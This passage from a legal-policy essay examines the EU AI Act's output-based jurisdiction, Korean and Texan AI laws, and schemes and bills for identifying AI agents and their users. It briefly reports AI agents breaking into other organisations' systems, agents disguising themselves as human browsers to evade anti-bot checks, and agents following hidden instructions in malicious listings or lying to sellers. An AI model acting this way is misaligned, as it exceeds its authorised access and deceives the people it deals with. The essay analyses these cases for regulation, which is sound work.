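Courts have dealt with similar uncertainty among humans. In *Summers v. Tice*, decided in California in 1948, two hunters fired carelessly in the same direction and a pellet hit their companion in the eye. The companion could not show who had fired it, so the court held both hunters liable unless one could prove the pellet was not his. German law has a comparable rule for people who take part in a dangerous act. Under the EU's product directive, when several companies are liable for the same damage, each is liable for all of it, and none can reduce what it owes the victim by pointing to a third party's contribution.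 Mishcon de Reya notes that the final UK statement also added analysis of harm with several causes.

These rules mostly assume that each defendant did something wrong or made something defective. But agents can cause trouble together even when each is working as designed. In 2011 two booksellers on Amazon used pricing software for the same biology textbook. One program set its price slightly below the other's, and the other set its price about 27 per cent above the first. Within weeks the book was listed at more than $23 million. Nobody bought it, and a price ceiling would have prevented the problem. When agents negotiate in words, it is harder to say what safeguard would serve the same purpose, or which side should install it.

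The seller may be using an agent too. If her agent had read the message about the replica and cut the price to €2,000 within seconds, a court would have to decide whether software can reasonably rely on a statement. Contract law attributes an agent's acts to its user, so it would be consistent to treat the seller as if she had believed the message too easily herself. She might then lose some or all of her compensation.

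If she wins against one defendant, that defendant will want the others to contribute. Under Rome II, the law under which it was liable to her also governs whether it can claim from them. A provider that paid under Ontario law would rely on Ontario law against the Brazilian company, while a user who paid under German law would rely on German law. With €20,000 at stake, most defendants would probably either pay without claiming from the others, or refuse to pay and wait for her to pursue them where they are based.

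## 2021–2026: Jurisdiction based on where AI output is used

The Hamburg seller could sue only after she had lost her money. The EU AI Act instead sets duties for companies before anyone is harmed. The European Commission proposed it in April 2021, and it entered into force in August 2024. Its jurisdiction is also output-based, meaning it can apply to companies that have never offered anything in Europe if someone in the EU uses what their AI system produced.

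### Who the Act covers

The first paragraph of the EU AI Act's *Article 2* lists who falls under it:

- (a) providers that place an AI system or a general-purpose AI model on the EU market, or put a system into service there, wherever the provider is based;
- (b) deployers that are established or located in the EU;
- (c) providers and deployers based outside the EU, "where the output produced by the AI system is used in the Union";
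- (d) importers and distributors of AI systems;
- (e) manufacturers that sell an AI system with their product under their own name;
- (f) authorised representatives of providers from outside the EU;
- (g) affected persons located in the EU.

Point (a) is ordinary product law. If the California company offers its agent to customers in Munich, it must follow the Act, just as a foreign toaster maker must follow EU safety rules. Point (b) covers a camera dealer in Munich who uses the agent, even if every message goes to Brazil. The Irish data centre that runs the agent is not a deployer, because it rents out computers and does not use the agent under its own authority.

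In *The Long-Arm Statute of the AI-Act and What to Do With It*, Bartylla argues that point (g) does not cover a company merely because its system affects someone in the EU, although the wording seems to say so. The European Parliament introduced the point for people affected by systems that were already on the EU market. The final text dropped that condition, but Bartylla finds no sign that lawmakers meant to change the policy. This reading seems right, since point (c) would have little purpose if affecting someone in the EU were enough to bring a company under the Act.

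Under the Act, a company that has an AI system developed for it and offers the system under its own name is the provider. The Toronto user is not a deployer, because the definition excludes personal, non-professional use. Someone who regularly resold lenses at a profit would be a deployer, because the Commission counts any activity that brings a regular economic benefit as professional. The provider keeps its duties even when the user is excluded.

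Point (c) covers AI systems but not general-purpose models. Gardhouse and colleagues describe it as covering both, but the article mentions only systems, and Bartylla also reads it as limited to them. If the Californian agent runs on another company's model, that company does not come under the Act merely because the agent wrote to someone in Germany, but it does if it places the model on the EU market.

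### The worry about outsourcing

Suppose a bank in Munich sends its loan applications to a contractor in Toronto, whose AI system scores the applicants and returns the scores. The contractor bought the system in Canada and runs it there, so nobody has placed it on the EU market or used it in the EU. Without the output rule in point (c), the bank could avoid the EU AI Act's rules on credit scoring by sending the work abroad. The Act's *Recital 22*, one of the introductory paragraphs that explain the law's purpose, describes a similar arrangement and justifies the rule as a way to prevent circumvention and protect people in the EU.

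Bartylla calls this outsourcing and distinguishes it from offshoring, where the company that wants the output runs the system itself, but abroad. For example, a foreign company might use AI at its headquarters to assess applicants for a job in the EU. For outsourcing, Bartylla would ask whether the contractor would have placed the system on the EU market if it had given the bank the system instead of just the scores. Offshoring involves no such handover, so it is harder to say where the output is used.

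Bartylla proposes to settle those cases in three steps. When a system controls physical equipment, its output is used where the equipment is. An AI system that cools a data centre in Toronto would therefore fall outside the Act, even if Europeans depended on the data centre. When another EU law already deals with much the same risk, that law's territorial limits apply, so the GDPR's rules on foreign companies would decide many cases about personal data. In the remaining cases, the output is used where the affected person is.

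The second step would let foreign companies rely on tests they already know, but it has little support in the text of the AI Act, since lawmakers could have copied the GDPR's limits into the Act and did not. The last step matters most for the lens agent, because Bartylla applies it to the Act's transparency duties. By that reasoning, a message to a seller in Hamburg is used in Germany.

### "Used" or "intended to be used"

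The Commission's 2021 proposal applied the EU AI Act where an AI system's output "is used in the Union". In June 2023 Parliament voted to change this to "intended to be used". The negotiators then restored "used" in the article but put "intended to be used" in the recital, and it is unclear why.

Under settled EU case law, a recital can help a court interpret an article but cannot override it. The history favours the literal reading, since lawmakers removed an intention requirement from the article. But they would hardly have written it into the recital if they wanted it to have no effect.

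In *The EU AI Act’s extraterritorial scope*, Hickman and Harper show how far a literal reading of the Act reaches. A design company in Britain uses an AI image generator to make a logo for a customer in Morocco, who later opens an office in France and uses the logo there. The Act applies to the design company because it is a deployer and the logo is AI output used in the EU, even though the company had no idea this would happen. Barring the customer by contract from using the logo in the EU would not rule this out, because the Act would still apply if the customer broke the contract.

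Requiring intention would spare the designer, but then a court has to decide whose intention counts. Bartylla thinks it must be the deployer's or the private user's, not the provider's, because providers generally don't care what happens to the output. Bartylla would also accept knowledge in place of intention. The contractor in Toronto meets that test because the contractor knows that the bank is in Munich.

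It works badly for agents, because an agent can choose for itself where its output goes. The Toronto user asked for lenses and did not know any of the sellers were German. If only the user's knowledge mattered, a provider could stay outside the Act by building agents that never tell their users which countries they contact.

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) take a middle position based on what a company could foresee. A foreign provider whose system is not on the EU market is not subject to the transparency duties solely because of "incidental, unforeseeable or unauthorised downstream use", though national authorities may still treat the output as non-compliant. A foreign deployer is covered if it foresees that people in the EU will receive the output, and posting a deepfake on a website that anyone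 can open is enough. This standard is much looser than the targeting test in *Alpenhof*.

The guidelines don't bind courts and cover only the transparency duties. But foreseeability is the best of the three readings, since it excuses the British designer without excusing a provider just because its customer wasn't paying attention.

### When an agent's act counts as output

The Act's definition of an AI system lists predictions, content, recommendations and decisions as examples of output that can influence "physical or virtual environments". The definition fits a chatbot easily because the person who reads the answer also uses it, whereas an agent's output often goes to somebody else.

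The message to the Hamburg seller is content, and she reads and answers it in Germany. The Commission's guidelines expressly cover people whom an agent contacts while carrying out a task for someone else. It would be closer to ordinary speech to say that the user in Toronto uses the message to buy a lens and the seller only receives it, since people don't say they "used" a sales call. But that reading would exclude the people whom the transparency rules are meant to protect.

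If the seller does use the message, the literal reading brings the California provider under the Act. A foreseeability test probably does too, because a company whose agent writes to sellers wherever it finds listings can expect some of them to be in Germany. "Downstream use" is also an odd description of a message that the agent itself sent there. Under an intention test, the provider is covered only if a court accepts that it meant its agent to reach sellers everywhere and that this intention includes Germany.

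If the agent had ordered from a shop in Munich instead of the one in Japan, the literal reading would cover the order, because it is a decision that changes something in Germany, where staff pack a lens in response. Under Bartylla's version of the intention test, the answer could depend on whether the agent showed the user the shop's address before paying. If it did, the user knew where the output was going. The user would still be exempt as a private person, but the provider would come under the Act because its customer had read a confirmation screen, which is a poor way to decide whether a law applies to a company.

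When the agent scrapes German listings and gives a shortlist to a user in Toronto, the output is used in Canada, so point (c) does not apply, although the GDPR might. Treating every page request as an output, on the grounds that it makes a German server do something, would bring a foreign company under the Act whenever its software opened a German website, which lawmakers can hardly have wanted.

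The argument is stronger when the agent does more than read. If the agent had got past a login on a German site instead of an Australian one, its actions would have changed something in a virtual environment in Germany. But the site's operator would not have chosen to use anything, and it would be strange to call the victim of a break-in a user of the output. An effects test would easily cover this case, so the word "used" makes the Act's rule narrower than an effects test for acts of this kind, although critics usually complain that the rule is too broad.

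### What the provider would have to do

The EU AI Act covers AI agents but often imposes few duties. *AI Agents Under EU Law* points out that the Act never defines agents, but that they meet every part of its definition of an AI system. The heaviest duties depend on what the system is for. An agent that screens job applicants is high-risk and needs risk management, human oversight and a formal assessment before release. An agent that summarises meeting notes is subject only to transparency duties, even if it runs on the same technology. The paper's nearest match to the lens agent is a personal assistant that handles email and books travel, which it puts mainly under the transparency rules in Article 50.

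A provider can make a general-purpose agent high-risk without intending to. Draft Commission guidelines from May 2026, discussed by Gardhouse and colleagues, treat a general-purpose system as high-risk unless its provider excludes high-risk uses in all its materials, including instructions and contracts. A disclaimer in the terms of service is not enough if other materials show that such uses are feasible and foreseeable. A provider that advertises its shopping agent as able to handle any task, including hiring, might therefore have to meet the requirements for recruitment software.

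Both papers give reasons to doubt that agents can meet those requirements. Gardhouse and colleagues note that the duty to be accurate assumes a correct answer exists, but there is none when, for example, an agent divides up scarce housing aid. *AI Agents Under EU Law* concludes that a high-risk agent cannot currently comply if its behaviour drifts after release in ways its provider cannot trace.

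Providers now have longer to work on this. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the high-risk rules in July because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. It did not change the list of who is covered. With the dates in DLA Piper's *Artificial Intelligence in the European Union*, the timetable is as follows:

| Rules | Apply from | Relevance to the lens agent |
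|---|---|---|
| Banned practices, such as harmful manipulation | 2 February 2025 | Apply to any AI system |
| General-purpose models | 2 August 2025; the Commission can enforce them since 2 August 2026 | Apply to the company that supplies the model |
| Telling people that they are dealing with AI | 2 August 2026 | Apply to the provider |
| Machine-readable marks on AI-made content | 2 August 2026; 2 December 2026 for systems already on the market | Apply to the provider |
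| High-risk uses, such as hiring and credit scoring | 2 December 2027 | Do not apply to shopping |
| High-risk AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2028 | Do not apply to shopping |

High-risk systems on the market before the relevant date may generally continue under the old rules until their design changes significantly. Agent providers may not benefit for long, because they often replace the underlying model.

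For the lens agent, the most important rule in force is the duty to tell people that they are dealing with AI. The Commission's guidelines apply this duty to agents that make bookings, negotiate or buy things. Such agents must disclose "both their artificial nature and the person on whose behalf they are acting". A provider that cannot predict whether its agent will meet a human must design it to identify itself wherever such contact is reasonably likely. A label at the top of an email is acceptable, but a line in the terms and conditions or a vague word like "assistant" is not. Calls between machines are exempt if no person is meant to see the result.

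Each message to a German seller would therefore have to state that an AI agent wrote it for the user in Toronto. Article 50 itself requires only that people learn they are dealing with AI. The requirement to identify the user comes from Commission guidelines, which do not bind courts, so a provider could challenge it. Naming the user to hundreds of strangers would also reduce the user's privacy.

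The notice might have made the Hamburg seller check the valuation before selling. If the provider left it out, a German court might treat article 50 as a law meant to protect people like her, which would help her claim. She would still have to show that she would have kept the lens if she had known.

The ban on manipulation is a less likely basis for action. It covers deceptive techniques that lead people into decisions they would not otherwise have made and that cause them significant harm. *AI Agents Under EU Law* reports that the AI Office, the Commission department that enforces much of the Act, considers this ban particularly relevant to agents. One false statement about a lens is probably not a "technique", but an agent that regularly lied to sellers to bring their prices down would be much closer to using one.

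### South Korea and Texas

South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, uses an effects test. It applies to conduct abroad that affects the Korean market or users in Korea. This appears broader than the EU rule, because it does not matter where the output is used. But the Act defines a user as someone who receives an AI product or service. If the lens agent wrote to ten sellers in Seoul, none of them would be a user, and ten messages would hardly affect the market. The Act's main transparency duty is also to tell users that a product relies on generative or high-impact AI, so it would not require anyone to tell the sellers.

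Foreign companies without an office in South Korea must appoint a domestic representative if they meet a size threshold, such as total annual revenue of 1 trillion won (about $700 million), AI revenue of 10 billion won, or a million daily users in the country. The representative answers to the government, and the foreign company is responsible if the representative breaks the law. The maximum fine for failing to appoint one is only 30 million won (about $20,000), and the government has promised not to impose fines for at least the first year. Large companies will probably comply anyway because they would otherwise risk losing their Korean customers.

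Texas's Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, also in force since January 2026, covers anyone who does business in Texas, develops or deploys an AI system there, or makes a product or service that Texans use. It therefore covers a foreign provider with subscribers in Houston. But a Houston seller who gets a message from a Canadian's agent is not obviously using the provider's product, so the Act might not cover the provider if it had no other connection with Texas.

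The Texan law also requires less of private companies. It mostly bans systems that someone builds or deploys for a harmful purpose, such as encouraging suicide or unlawfully discriminating. Only the state's attorney general can enforce it, after giving the company 60 days to fix the problem. Its notice requirements apply mainly to government agencies and health care. Of the three laws, only the EU's would give the seller a right to know that she was bargaining with software.

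### Is output a good basis for jurisdiction?

The best reason for the EU's rule is that it protects people where they live. The Hamburg seller needs the same warning whether the provider has thousands of customers in Munich or sells only in North America, and she can't know which. The rule also removes an incentive to move work abroad. If European companies could avoid the Act by sending credit scoring or recruitment to a contractor in Toronto, companies that complied at home would be at a disadvantage.

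The most common objection is that companies cannot foresee where their output will end up. This is a good objection to the literal reading, but the Commission's guidelines largely answer it. Bartylla would go further and excuse any provider that took all reasonable steps to keep its output out of the EU, such as warning its users. Bartylla argues that such a provider would otherwise bear duties because of another person's actions, which would be disproportionate under the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights.

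The British designer had little control over where a logo went, but an agent's provider can usually have the agent skip sellers in the EU. Bartylla's defence would therefore be fair to providers of agents, though they should have to do more than display a warning. But some providers will exclude Europe, which a small provider might think cheaper than adding a label. Sellers in Hamburg would then lose foreign buyers because of a law meant to protect them.

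Overlapping laws are a second concern. The EU, South Korea and Texas each use a different test, so one company may have to check all three to find out which apply. Johnson and Post had the same worry about websites. The duties rarely contradict each other, and a provider that labels every message as AI-written will satisfy most of them. The EU's requirement that an agent say whom it acts for is more likely to cause a conflict, since another country's privacy law might forbid giving out a user's name without consent. The provider could ask users for consent when they sign up, but it would have to know about both laws first. South Korea's size thresholds sensibly limit this burden, at least for the duty to appoint a representative, but the EU's output rule has no minimum size.

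The third objection is that the EU cannot enforce the rule against a company that has nothing in Europe. Ofcom's dispute with 4chan and the unpaid fines against Clearview make this a serious objection. But the rule can still work when somebody in the EU wants the output. The bank in Munich has a licence and customers to lose, so it will insist on a contractor that complies. The German seller has no such influence over the Toronto user's agent. Output-based jurisdiction is therefore most useful for the outsourcing that lawmakers had in mind, and much weaker against an agent that contacts Europeans uninvited.

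### Representatives and enforcement so far

The Act requires some foreign providers to appoint an authorised representative in the EU. The provider gives the representative a written mandate to keep its technical documents for ten years, hand them to authorities on request and cooperate with investigations. Authorities can contact the representative instead of the provider. The representative must resign if it has reason to think the provider is breaking the Act, and must tell the authorities why. Authorities can fine it for neglecting its own tasks, but unlike a representative under the Digital Services Act, it is not generally liable for the provider's breaches.

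The requirement to appoint an EU representative covers far fewer companies than the output rule does. Providers of general-purpose models, except for some open-source ones, must appoint a representative before they offer the model on the EU market. From December 2027, providers of high-risk systems must do the same. The provider of a shopping agent that is not high-risk does not need a representative for it. Even a high-risk provider apparently doesn't need one if its only link with the EU is that someone there uses the output, because it is not offering anything on the EU market. The Act therefore leaves authorities without a local contact for the companies they will find hardest to reach.

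Which authority would pursue the California provider depends on who developed its model. Under the July 2026 amendments, the AI Office generally supervises a system when the same company or group developed both the system and its model. If the provider licenses its model from someone else, national authorities are responsible, and DLA Piper notes that member states have been slow to designate them. Stan (2026) reports in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* that the AI Office's evaluation unit had only 36 staff just before the Office's new powers began.

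Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to inspect general-purpose AI models, restrict access to them and fine their providers up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, 2026). Before that, the AI Office had relied mainly on technical talks with companies, according to *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act* (CADE Project). The office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). More than thirty providers received one, according to *Bruselas manda sus primeras cartas del AI Act* (TIC's en la Web, 2026). Some requests concerned safety and others copyright and training data, particularly at companies that had stayed out of the earlier talks.

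The EU AI Office questioned OpenAI and Anthropic, among others, after agents from both companies got into other organisations' systems during the summer. It had found the documents the two companies volunteered insufficient, according to a Euronews report relayed in Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026). In September a Commission spokesman said that in extreme cases the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" (quoted in Cornelißen, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, 2026).

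Constantin (2026) reports in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that lawyers dispute whether the Act covers these incidents. The output rule gives the AI Office limited help here because it does not extend to models. The Act also excludes research and testing before a model or system reaches the market, though not testing in real-world conditions. Andrš (2026) argues in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* that a model may fall under the Act even if its developer never releases it to the public.

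OpenAI and Anthropic both have offices in Dublin and many European customers, so the EU has considerable leverage over them. No authority appears to have fined a company under the AI Act when its only connection with the EU was that someone there used its output. The California provider would have only that connection if it sold its agent only in North America. A German authority could write to the provider about the unlabelled messages, but the authority would have no representative to contact and no EU sales to stop.

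## 2023–2026: Proposals to identify agents and their users

A German authority can write to the California provider about an unlabelled message only if it can work out whose agent sent it. In a December 2023 paper on governing agents, OpenAI suggested that each running agent carry a unique identifier linked to information about its user, much as a company has a registration number. Researchers have since worked out what such an identifier could contain, and internet and payment companies have built parts of the system. Most of those parts help a website find out which company runs an agent, while fewer help identify its user.

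### What an identifier has to show

People need different information from an agent identifier depending on when they check it. When the message about her lens arrives, the Hamburg seller wants to know whether software wrote it, who the software acts for and whether that person will honour a deal. She probably wouldn't need the buyer's name to start haggling if a company she trusted confirmed that the buyer was a real adult in Canada.

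A month later, after losing €20,000, she needs a reference that the provider can match to one task among millions, and eventually a name and an address where a court can serve papers. The court will need evidence that this agent sent the message, that nobody altered it afterwards, and that the user had told the agent to do something like it. It will also need to know where the user lives, which the agent's Irish IP address does not reveal.

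### From agent cards to signed permission

*Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan, Ezell et al., 2024) proposed giving agents identifiers, monitoring them live and logging what they do. An identifier could show only that an agent was involved, or it could specify which one. An "agent card" attached to the identifier could describe the underlying system (its test results and past incidents), the particular agent (its goal, tools and permissions) and the people behind it, including the user. A regulator who received reports of a financial scam could use the identifier on the transactions to find the card and ask the company running the agent to shut it down.

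*IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) proposes giving an ID to each "instance" of an AI system, which is roughly one user's session with it. Identifying the model alone would not help much, because thousands of people use the same one. One user may have told it to cheat, and an attacker may have hijacked another user's session. The company that runs the agent would issue a code with one part for the system and one for the instance, and link it to a description of the system, a database of known incidents, and the IDs of any agents that created this one or that it created. The paper proposes adding the user's name to this basic information only where the stakes are high, and perhaps letting only government authorities see it.

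The researchers illustrate the links between agents with a case of telephone fraud. A user tells an agent to make scam calls, and the agent starts several others, some of them run by different companies. The telephone company records the ID behind each call. Police then obtain the companies' logs, probably with a warrant, and follow the links back to the first agent and its user. The researchers concede that police could also trace internet addresses and that IDs might only save time. Saving time may matter more across borders than they allow, because some providers delete their logs quickly.

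Chan, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Infrastructure for AI Agents*, treat the user's identity as a separate problem, which they call identity binding. It involves checking who a person or company is, then linking that identity to an agent or its actions. They compare this to number plates, which registries connect to drivers. The name need not be public. A trusted intermediary could hold it and release it for a lawsuit, or a credential could show only that a real person is responsible.

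*Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025) proposes a scheme that lets a website verify that it is dealing with an AI agent, that the agent acts for a specific person, and that this person gave it the necessary permission. The permission check is needed because a user's identity does not show that the user allowed a particular act. In one of the paper's examples, a doctor's agent logs in to a medical portal as if it were the doctor. The agent can read only text, so it ignores a specialist's video examination, and the doctor overlooks the caveat at the end of the agent's diagnosis. If the agent's credential had stated this limitation, the portal could have asked a human to review the video.

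### A signed errand, step by step

These schemes depend on digital signatures. The signer has two matching keys, keeps one secret and publishes the other. Anyone with the published key can check that the holder of the secret key signed a text and that nobody has changed it since. For the purchase from the Japanese shop, a full version would work like this:

1. An identity service that already knows the user, such as a bank or an email company, confirms who the user is.
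2. The provider puts the agent's public key in a directory that anyone can consult.
3. The user signs a delegation, which allows this agent to ask about lenses and to spend up to 100,000 yen until Friday.
4. The agent signs each request to the shop. The signature covers the shop's web address and the time, so that nobody can reuse it elsewhere or next week.
5. The shop fetches the public key, checks the signature and reads the delegation. It refuses the order if the user has revoked the delegation or the price exceeds the limit.
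6. The shop and the provider both log the order under the agent's ID. If there is a dispute, the shop quotes the ID and the provider finds the account in Toronto.

South and colleagues propose using three signed statements, called tokens: one about the user, one about the agent, and a delegation that links the two. Their proposal extends two standards, OAuth, which can let an app read your calendar, and OpenID Connect, which can let you log in to a site with an email account.

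Those standards fit agents badly without modification. *AI Identity* (2026) explains that OAuth assumes a person is there to consent and that one app will then use one service. An agent may act hours later and call on several services in a row. Developers often get around this by letting the agent present the user's own token, so the site treats the agent as the user. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025) recommends a token that names both the user and the agent. For chains of agents, *OpenID Connect for Agents (OIDC-A) 1.0* (2025) would have each agent pass on no more authority than it received, and have the recipient check the whole chain. If the lens agent consulted a Brazilian company's valuation agent, it could share the photographs of a lens without passing on the right to spend money.

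A complete chain would give a court good evidence that the user authorised this agent and that the agent placed the order, but not that the agent told the truth or that the user wanted this particular lens. An agent's signatures remain valid even after it follows hidden instructions in a malicious listing. Chan and colleagues warn that attackers may also misuse someone else's ID, and that investigators should not treat an ID as conclusive.

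If a shop had read the signed limit and took 120,000 yen for the lenses anyway, it could not claim ignorance, and the user would have a stronger case against paying. But a shop that can read the limit also learns the most the buyer will pay. It would be better for the card company to check the limit, so that the shop learns only that the payment failed.

### What companies have built

For decades, websites have recognised bots mainly by their internet addresses and by the user-agent string, a line of text in which a browser or bot names itself. Anyone can copy that line. In 2024 the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) published HTTP Message Signatures, a standard for signing web requests. Engineers at Cloudflare and Google then drafted Web Bot Auth, which applies the standard to bots and agents. Each signed request identifies the key needed to check its signature and gives the address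 of a directory, usually on the operator's website, where the receiving site can fetch that key. Cloudflare relays traffic between visitors and a large share of the world's websites, and can check signatures for the sites' owners.

Payment companies have gone further, because they need to know whether a customer agreed to pay. Under Google's Agent Payments Protocol, published in September 2025, the user signs a "mandate" for a specific basket of goods at a specific price. A user who wants the agent to buy later, unattended, signs conditions in advance, such as the type of product and a maximum price. Another mandate shows the bank or card network that an agent took part.

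Visa followed in October 2025 with the Trusted Agent Protocol, which it developed with Cloudflare using the same web signatures. Visa approves agents and lists their keys. An approved agent signs a request that is valid at one shop for a short time and shows whether the agent is browsing or paying. The agent can also pass on details that let the shop recognise a returning customer.

| Scheme | What a valid signature proves | What it leaves open |
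|---|---|---|
| Web Bot Auth | Whoever controls a certain web domain sent the request | Who the user is, and whether the user asked for this |
| Google's mandate for a specific basket | The user approved these goods at this price | Whether the goods match their description |
| Google's mandate with advance conditions | The user set these conditions | Whether a purchase that meets them is one the user would have wanted |
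| Visa's protocol | Visa has approved this agent, and it is visiting this shop | What the user told the agent to do |

With Web Bot Auth, a provider may sign all its customers' requests with the same key. If the lens agent had signed its visits to websites in twelve countries, each site could have learned that the California company ran it, but nothing about Toronto. How much a key reveals also depends on the domain it belongs to. A well-known company's domain identifies someone a court can summon, but a domain that a stranger registered last week may not identify anyone.

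Naming the user can also mislead people into thinking that the agent serves only the user. A developer can set up a shopping agent to favour shops that share revenue with it, and the user may never find out. The Regulatory Review's *Regulating Agentic Artificial Intelligence* (2026) summarises an article by law professor Christina Lee, who calls such developers "shadow principals" and thinks agency law doesn't clearly account for them. A useful identifier would disclose such interests as well as the user's permission.

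The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) began an initiative on agent standards in February 2026. That month, its cybersecurity centre asked for comments on a project to show how organisations could identify agents and control what they may do. Companies would not have to adopt the results. The project mainly concerns agents inside organisations, so it does little to help a seller who gets a message from a stranger's agent.

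### How many agents identify themselves

Staufer and colleagues checked the public documents of their 30 agents, as of the end of 2025, for how the agents identify themselves. For 21 of them, they found no documented practice of disclosing by default that the agent is AI. Seven had a published, stable user-agent string and a published range of internet addresses, so that a site could recognise them. Six used strings resembling those of the Chrome browser and connected from home or local addresses, which makes them look like human visitors. Only OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent signed its requests.

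The researchers read documents and did not test the agents, so an agent may behave better or worse than its documentation suggests. Only four companies sent substantive comments on their entries. Signing may have spread during 2026, since Visa's and Google's protocols were only months old at the cut-off.

Site owners use a file called robots.txt to ask bots to stay away from some or all pages. Staufer and colleagues found six agents whose makers say their crawlers respect the file, and 16 with no clear statement about it or about how they gain access to sites. One company, Browser Use, advertises that its agent gets past anti-bot systems and browses "like a human". Perplexity argues that an assistant fetching a page for its user works like a human assistant and need not follow rules meant for crawlers.

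In 2025, researchers at Duke University tested whether bots complied with robots.txt by varying the file's instructions on their institution's websites. Over 40 days, they followed 130 bots that identified themselves and many that did not. Bots complied less often as the instructions became stricter, and some types, including AI search crawlers, rarely checked the file. TollBit, a company that helps publishers charge bots for access, reported that AI bots ignored robots.txt in about 13 per cent of their requests in the second quarter of 2025, up from about 3 per cent at the end of 2024. TollBit has a commercial interest in the problem, but its figures are consistent with the Duke results. Both studies mostly measured crawlers, and an agent doing a single task may be even less likely to read the file.

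Providers have a reason to stay hidden, because a site that can recognise an agent can block it, as Amazon wanted to do with Perplexity's. A provider that signs honestly may lose access that a competitor keeps by imitating Chrome. While this remains true, few providers will sign unless they get something in return, such as a payment that goes through or a right to enter.

### Bills in Congress and New York

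Senator Mark Warner's AI AGENT Act would require large online platforms to let customers use an agent of their choice, and in exchange the agent's provider would have to register with the Federal Trade Commission (FTC). Warner introduced it on 21 July 2026, the day OpenAI admitted that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The bill is before the Senate Commerce Committee, according to Davis Wright Tremaine (2026), an American law firm.

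The June discussion draft from Senator Mark Warner's office, the *AI AGENT Act of 2026* (2026), defines a large platform as one with more than 50 million customers or subscribers in the United States in a month. The FTC would write rules that let a platform verify that an agent's request comes from a real user, and let the user easily withdraw permission. NIST would identify or write standards for limited and revocable delegations, for checking an agent's identity and registration, and for records of what the agent does.

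Agents would have to keep those records in real time and show them to the user on request. They could not pass their authority to another company's agent without the user's specific permission. A platform could refuse an agent whose provider had not registered, or one that repeatedly facilitated fraud, and would have to report to the FTC when it denied access on security grounds. The provider could appeal. The FTC would count each affected user as a separate violation when calculating fines, so a small fault could be expensive.

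The draft gives the right to "each end user" of a large platform, so a Canadian customer of an American marketplace could apparently rely on it. It would also give the FTC some leverage over foreign providers without having to collect fines abroad, because an unregistered agent could lose access to the platforms its customers most want to use. The Japanese shop and the 400 sellers would gain little unless they sold through such a platform. One reason is that the records go to the user, so anyone else who had lost money would still need a court or an authority to obtain them.

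Davis Wright Tremaine identify two more gaps in the bill. It does not settle when an agent binds its user or who bears the loss when an authenticated agent goes wrong. It is also written for agents that enter through a separate interface, and does not address an agent that controls the user's own browser and appears to the site as the user. The Ninth Circuit's August ruling favours that browser design, so providers have a legal reason to keep using the agents that the bill would do least to identify.

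Publishers want the law to make operators identify their bots without giving them a right of access in return. New York's legislature passed the Stealth Crawler Prohibition Act on 5 June 2026, but the governor had not signed it by mid-October. According to Martinez, Eissa and Brandenburg (2026) in *Web Scraping Digest*, the act would cover any software that accesses a news site, expressly including AI agents. The software would have to state its name and version, the company behind it and every use its operator might make of the content. An operator that failed to disclose this and harmed the site could face civil penalties of up to $15,000 a day for each violation.

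The New York bill protects any qualifying news site with at least 1,000 monthly users in New York, wherever the publisher is based. A camera magazine in Munich with enough New York readers might qualify, so the bill could apply to an agent in Ireland that read the magazine for someone in Toronto. Before filing a lawsuit, a publisher could get a subpoena ordering an internet provider to identify the agent's operator. Martinez and colleagues point out that the bill does not appear to restrict what the publisher then does with the name.

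A federal bill, the Stealth Bot Prohibition Act, is broader. Three members of the House introduced it on 23 July, and two senators introduced their own version in November. Brown (2026) explains in *What the proposed Stealth Bot Prohibition Act could mean beyond AI scraping* that the bill would forbid using a hidden bot in a way likely to burden a website. It would separately forbid disguising a bot as a human in connection with generative AI, which could cover the agents that imitate Chrome. Fines would be up to $53,000 per violation, according to Stan (2026) in *300 publishers take their fight against AI stealth bots to Congress*.

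After the summer's break-ins, two House members also proposed a Stop Rogue AI Act to set national standards for identifying, monitoring and shutting down dangerous agents inside government and corporate networks, according to IANS's *US lawmakers seek controls on rogue AI* (2026).

### Privacy and anonymous reading

If agents do people's shopping, reading and correspondence, a record of an agent's actions is close to a record of its user's life. Chan and colleagues raised this concern in their first paper, noting that agents could be easier to watch than people because one company sees everything an agent does. An ID that stays the same across sites could work like a tracking cookie. Companies might use it to rank customers, and a government could order the provider to reveal the user's identity.

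The researchers' main answer is to collect less information and show it to fewer people. An authority may need only totals, or records with the names removed. They point to the US commodity markets regulator, which collects traders' personal details only above a certain trading volume. Bank customer checks are a familiar model. A bank verifies its customers' identities, but shops that take their cards do not see their passports, and police can get a name from the bank if they have legal grounds.

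This protects users well against snooping by shops and advertisers, but less well against governments, because a government that controls the company or its staff can demand the list that connects IDs to people. Bank checks are also costly and exclude people who lack the right papers. Applying them to everyone who wants help buying a lens would be excessive, though a provider that charges for its agent already has a card number that leads to a bank.

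Civil-liberties groups defend anonymity, at least for software that reads public pages. In *Breaking the Open Web Won't Stop the Bad Bots*, Bailey and Vartanian (2026) cite a Wall Street Journal investigation that used scraping to analyse over 31,000 financial disclosures from 12,000 senior officials. It found that nearly a quarter of federal officials traded stock in industries that their agencies regulated. Brown gives the further examples of researchers who study discrimination and lawyers who gather evidence. If such visitors had to identify themselves and state their purpose, the people under investigation could show them different content. Internet Archive (2026), which preserves old web pages, objects that the New York bill would stop useful bots along with abusive ones. Daly and Noble (2026), of the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), make a similar objection to the federal bill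 in *The Stealth Bot Prohibition Act Doesn't Target Bad Bots*.

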